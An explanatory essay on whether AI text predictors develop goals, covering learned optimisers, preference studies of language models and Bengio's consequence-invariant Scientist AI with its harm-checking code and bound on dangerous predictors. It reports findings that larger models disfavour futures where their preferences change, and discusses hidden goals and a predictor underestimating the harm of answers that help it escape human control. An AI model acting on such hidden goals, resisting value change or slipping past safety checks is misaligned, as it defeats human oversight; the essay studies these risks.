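A predictor might still acquire a goal as a side effect of learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how training could produce a learned optimiser, a network that searches through possible outputs and scores them by a criterion it represents internally. That criterion may differ from the training objective. For example, a program trained on mazes whose exits are always green might learn to search for green things, and the difference would go unnoticed until it was given a maze with a green wall and a blue exit.

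Hubinger and colleagues thought a network was more likely to learn to search for ways to meet a goal when it has to cope with many different situations and has little room to memorise a rule for each. Both conditions could hold for a predictor. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network may do best by working out which moves lead to a win. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs that the chess network Leela looks ahead. Its activity contained information about moves two turns later, and disturbing this information made its choices worse. But Leela had learned from games played to win, so this doesn't show that training on prediction alone produces a search.

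Even if a text predictor did search for winning moves, the goal of winning would belong first to the player it was predicting. The network would represent winning as an outcome and use it to select an output, but only because that player wants to win. When the next move in the text is by a bad player, the same network should predict a blunder.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. For example, a model that continues a letter from an employee begging to keep her job will write more pleading, because such letters usually continue that way. If a user asks for the manager's reply instead, the model may argue for the dismissal just as well, which suggests that it has no preference about the job itself. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) similarly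 compared a chatbot to an actor playing a role.

The comparison is less reassuring once the model can act. If an engineer connects the model to an email account, a pleading letter it sends may have the same effect whether the model wanted anything or only predicted what someone would write. A model that consistently plays one character would also be hard to distinguish from a system with that character's goals.

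### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a preference.

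To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The predicted chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The utilities have no meaning on their own. As Abel and Ho point out, a number such as 4.3 says nothing about an outcome until one knows which preferences the numbers encode.

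Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models rarely had cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Cycles appeared in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if preferences were random. Larger models also had more definite preferences, and utilities fitted to those preferences predicted their choices better.

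Consistency alone is weak evidence of a goal. A program that always chose the description that comes first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle of preferences. But some of the other results are harder to explain with such a simple rule. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Larger models also tended to value a situation more if it was likely to lead to a good outcome. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models apparently used knowledge of which situations lead to which outcomes.

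Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This comes closer to showing that the utilities guide behaviour, but the models only had to name a painting, not do anything to save it.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had changed, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show the models actively resist change.

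The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. One difficulty is that the models were forced to choose, so indifference would be recorded as a preference. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that results of this kind can change considerably with the format of the question. When they asked GPT-4o about lives in different countries and allowed a neutral answer, it mostly gave one.

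Another difficulty is that a model may be predicting how someone would answer. People have fairly consistent preferences about things like parrots and money, and larger models predict people better, so their answers should become more consistent whether or not they have preferences themselves. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the training text makes the preferences of different models more alike as the models grow. This could be because the models get better at predicting people's answers, or because they acquire values from the text.

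The study doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because developers also train assistants such as GPT-4o on human ratings. A preference could come from either stage of training.

### What reward does to a predictor

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the two stages more directly. They took the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, trained only to predict text, and versions trained further using human preferences. They measured how well each model predicted nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with chatbots.

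They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. Suppose people continue "I'd like a cup of" with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on what people write. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 has a perplexity of about 3.3. If the second model writes the text itself, it picks "tea" 90% of the time, and its perplexity on that text is about 1.4.

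This is roughly what Li and colleagues found. The preference-trained models predicted other people's text worse than their base models did, even when the text was chatbot conversations. The gap remained after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on similar text. But the preference-trained models were very good at predicting their own text. When writing, they gave their most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

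The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. The preference-trained models often returned to the same phrases in the same order, with different text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases an implicit blueprint. They argue that anything that acts towards a distant result has to make its own future behaviour fairly predictable, because it can't plan around random steps. A predictor, by contrast, has to preserve the uncertainty in what it predicts. If so, a network of limited size can't be as good as possible at both.

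The repeated phrases are weak evidence of a goal, however, since a model that had only learned one stock answer would also repeat itself. The study covered only a few models of the Llama 2 generation, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random starts. Predicting a news story also differs from predicting the result of one's own action, and a model could become worse at the first while becoming better at the second. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures the second at 710 points in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, by comparing the probability of what really happened after an action with that of a mismatched observation.

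Still, Li and colleagues' results make it risky to draw conclusions about predictors from how chatbots behave. They suggest that a system might do better to keep a separate predictor and consult it when deciding how to act. Bengio's Scientist AI separates prediction from action in a similar way.

### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that understands people's goals without adopting them. Their first step is to rewrite most sentences in the training text as records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website said so in 2025. Only measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said "Hello!", so the predictor learns that people greet one another without having to greet anyone itself.

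The second step is to have the predictor estimate whether each claim is true. Whenever a record contains the claim *x*, a component called the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the record. Other hidden variables might describe what the speaker knew or wanted.

Suppose two careless posts name Sydney as Australia's capital and an atlas names Canberra. Suppose also that these are the only two candidates and equally likely at first, that such posts are right 60% of the time and the atlas 99% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the capital is Canberra, the probability of these three claims is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.99, or 0.158. If it is Sydney, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.0036. The probability that the capital is Canberra is therefore 0.158/(0.158 + 0.0036), or about 98%, but a model trained only to continue such text would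 favour Sydney because most of the sources name it.

The predictor would have to learn from the rest of the data how reliable different sources are. If every source had copied the same mistake, the predictor could give a wrong answer with high confidence. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest in the limited sense that its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects those answers would have.

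The third step makes this precise. Let *D*ₙ be the *n* training records and *P*₀ the probabilities before any data, which favour simple explanations. The target for a question *y* in context *x* is

*P*ₙ(*y*|*x*) = *P*₀(*y*|*x*, *D*ₙ),

the probability that follows from the data by Bayes' rule. The training program adjusts the predictor *Q* to reduce a loss that is zero only when *Q* gives exactly these probabilities. Nobody can calculate them exactly for so many statements, so a real predictor would only approximate them.

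### Training that ignores consequences

The fourth step is consequence invariance, which means that the training process never selects a predictor for what its outputs cause after release. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of a vaccine, or even of its own forecasts. But nobody may choose one version over another because its released forecasts had good results or made the world easier to predict. Engineers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further records to explain.

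In the café example, this means training can't favour the false forecast of "quiet". The same restriction rules out training a chatbot on users' approval of its answers, since approval is an effect of an answer.

Bengio and colleagues also define an invariant training process mathematically. Suppose two possible futures have the same past and are equally likely at the outset. If someone swaps them everywhere, including in the predictor's answers, the training process should treat the swapped predictor exactly as it treated the original.

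In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and published forecasts can influence its direction. Left and right are otherwise interchangeable. Let *b*(*z*) be the predicted probability of a step to the right at position *z*, minus 0.5. A predictor that respects the symmetry has

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*),

so *b*(0) must be 0. A predictor that tried to steer the marker to position 5 from everywhere would have to favour one direction at 0, so it would break the rule. But one that steered the marker towards 0 would not, because this treats left and right alike. The definition therefore excludes some kinds of steering but not all.

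The fifth step is to put any necessary agency into separate code that people can inspect. This code decides when to consult the predictor, which tools to use and whether to release an answer. Before releasing an answer, it has the predictor estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of that harm. If an answer would raise *p* from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so code with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

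This code selects outputs for their effects, so the whole system can have a goal in the strict sense. The predictor estimates harm, and programmers wrote the rule for using that estimate.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

A predictor that exactly matched *P*ₙ would have no aims of its own, but a real one will make errors, and some patterns of error could be dangerous. For example, it might consistently underestimate the harm of answers that help it escape from human control. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even after the safety check, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They prove that at any point in training,

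*P*(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Both quantities are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training raises this share by a factor of at most 1,000, then at most one in a million is dangerous afterwards. This holds however training distributes predictors among the bands, because the overall share is an average of the shares in each band and can't exceed the largest of them.

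The proof is simple once *C*_bad exists, and most of the argument concerns why *C*_bad and *R*_shell should be small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C*_bad to be small because training has no signal that points towards harmful effects, and *R*_shell to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's safety check would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

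They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But a learned optimiser would make them dependent. If one predictor in a million contained a hidden goal that produced all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors have to form a rare pattern whatever produces them. They also acknowledge that the pattern could stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that leave many predictors at about the same loss. Whether harmful errors lie in such directions is probably the most important open question about the bound.

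The argument also assumes that the initial probabilities and the choice of data are neutral, and that nobody selected the records to steer the predictor towards some result. It further assumes that the exact probabilities *P*ₙ are safe to use with the check. They might not be, because the data could lack evidence of some danger, and many answers that each carry a small risk could add up to a large one.

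Researchers can test part of this by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if a search found none, because the search might have missed them.

### Knowledge, experiments and self-fulfilling forecasts

A predictor might contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues reduce this problem by having the Explainer state its hidden variables in ordinary language and the predictor then estimate how likely each one is. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should then conflict with the other probabilities and raise the loss. They accept that a network could still contain information that it can't express in words, so this only partly solves the problem.

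A forecast can also affect what it forecasts. Suppose publishing a probability *q* that the café will be busy makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*. Only *q* = 0.5 remains correct after publication. In other cases, any of several forecasts would come true if published, and a predictor with a hidden aim could choose among them. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the separate code, which must follow stated criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm.

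Another objection is that a scientist has to run experiments, and that a system that only predicts would fall behind systems that act. Bengio and colleagues answer that the code can search databases, run simulations and use other tools, then give the results to the predictor. Any learned component that chooses among tools should be judged by whether its choices improve the predictions, not by whether they change the world in some preferred way. It would still select actions to reduce error, so it could have accuracy as a goal even though the predictor doesn't. Training the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would break consequence invariance, and the safety argument would no longer apply.

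LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit whose research Bengio leads, plans to use such a predictor to check the actions of other AI systems and to suggest scientific hypotheses. Its announcement of the work, LawZero (2026), concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This goes further than the theorem, which limits the chance of a dangerous predictor but not how inaccurate a safe one might be. A separate argument for accuracy holds only as data and computing power grow without limit. The announcement also notes that the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built around the predictor.

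The design is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of text into records must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. If the conversion recorded a persuasive essay as a set of facts, the predictor would learn the writer's opinions as truths.

The theorem also does not explain how concepts form. It starts with statements in natural language, so people have already chosen the words, such as "capital" and "harm", and the distinctions they mark. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor will learn what these words mean from enough records, and cite existing language models as support. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what somebody claimed. Passing such tests would show that a predictor trained without regard to consequences can learn to use human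 concepts, but not that it would have formed the same concepts without human words.
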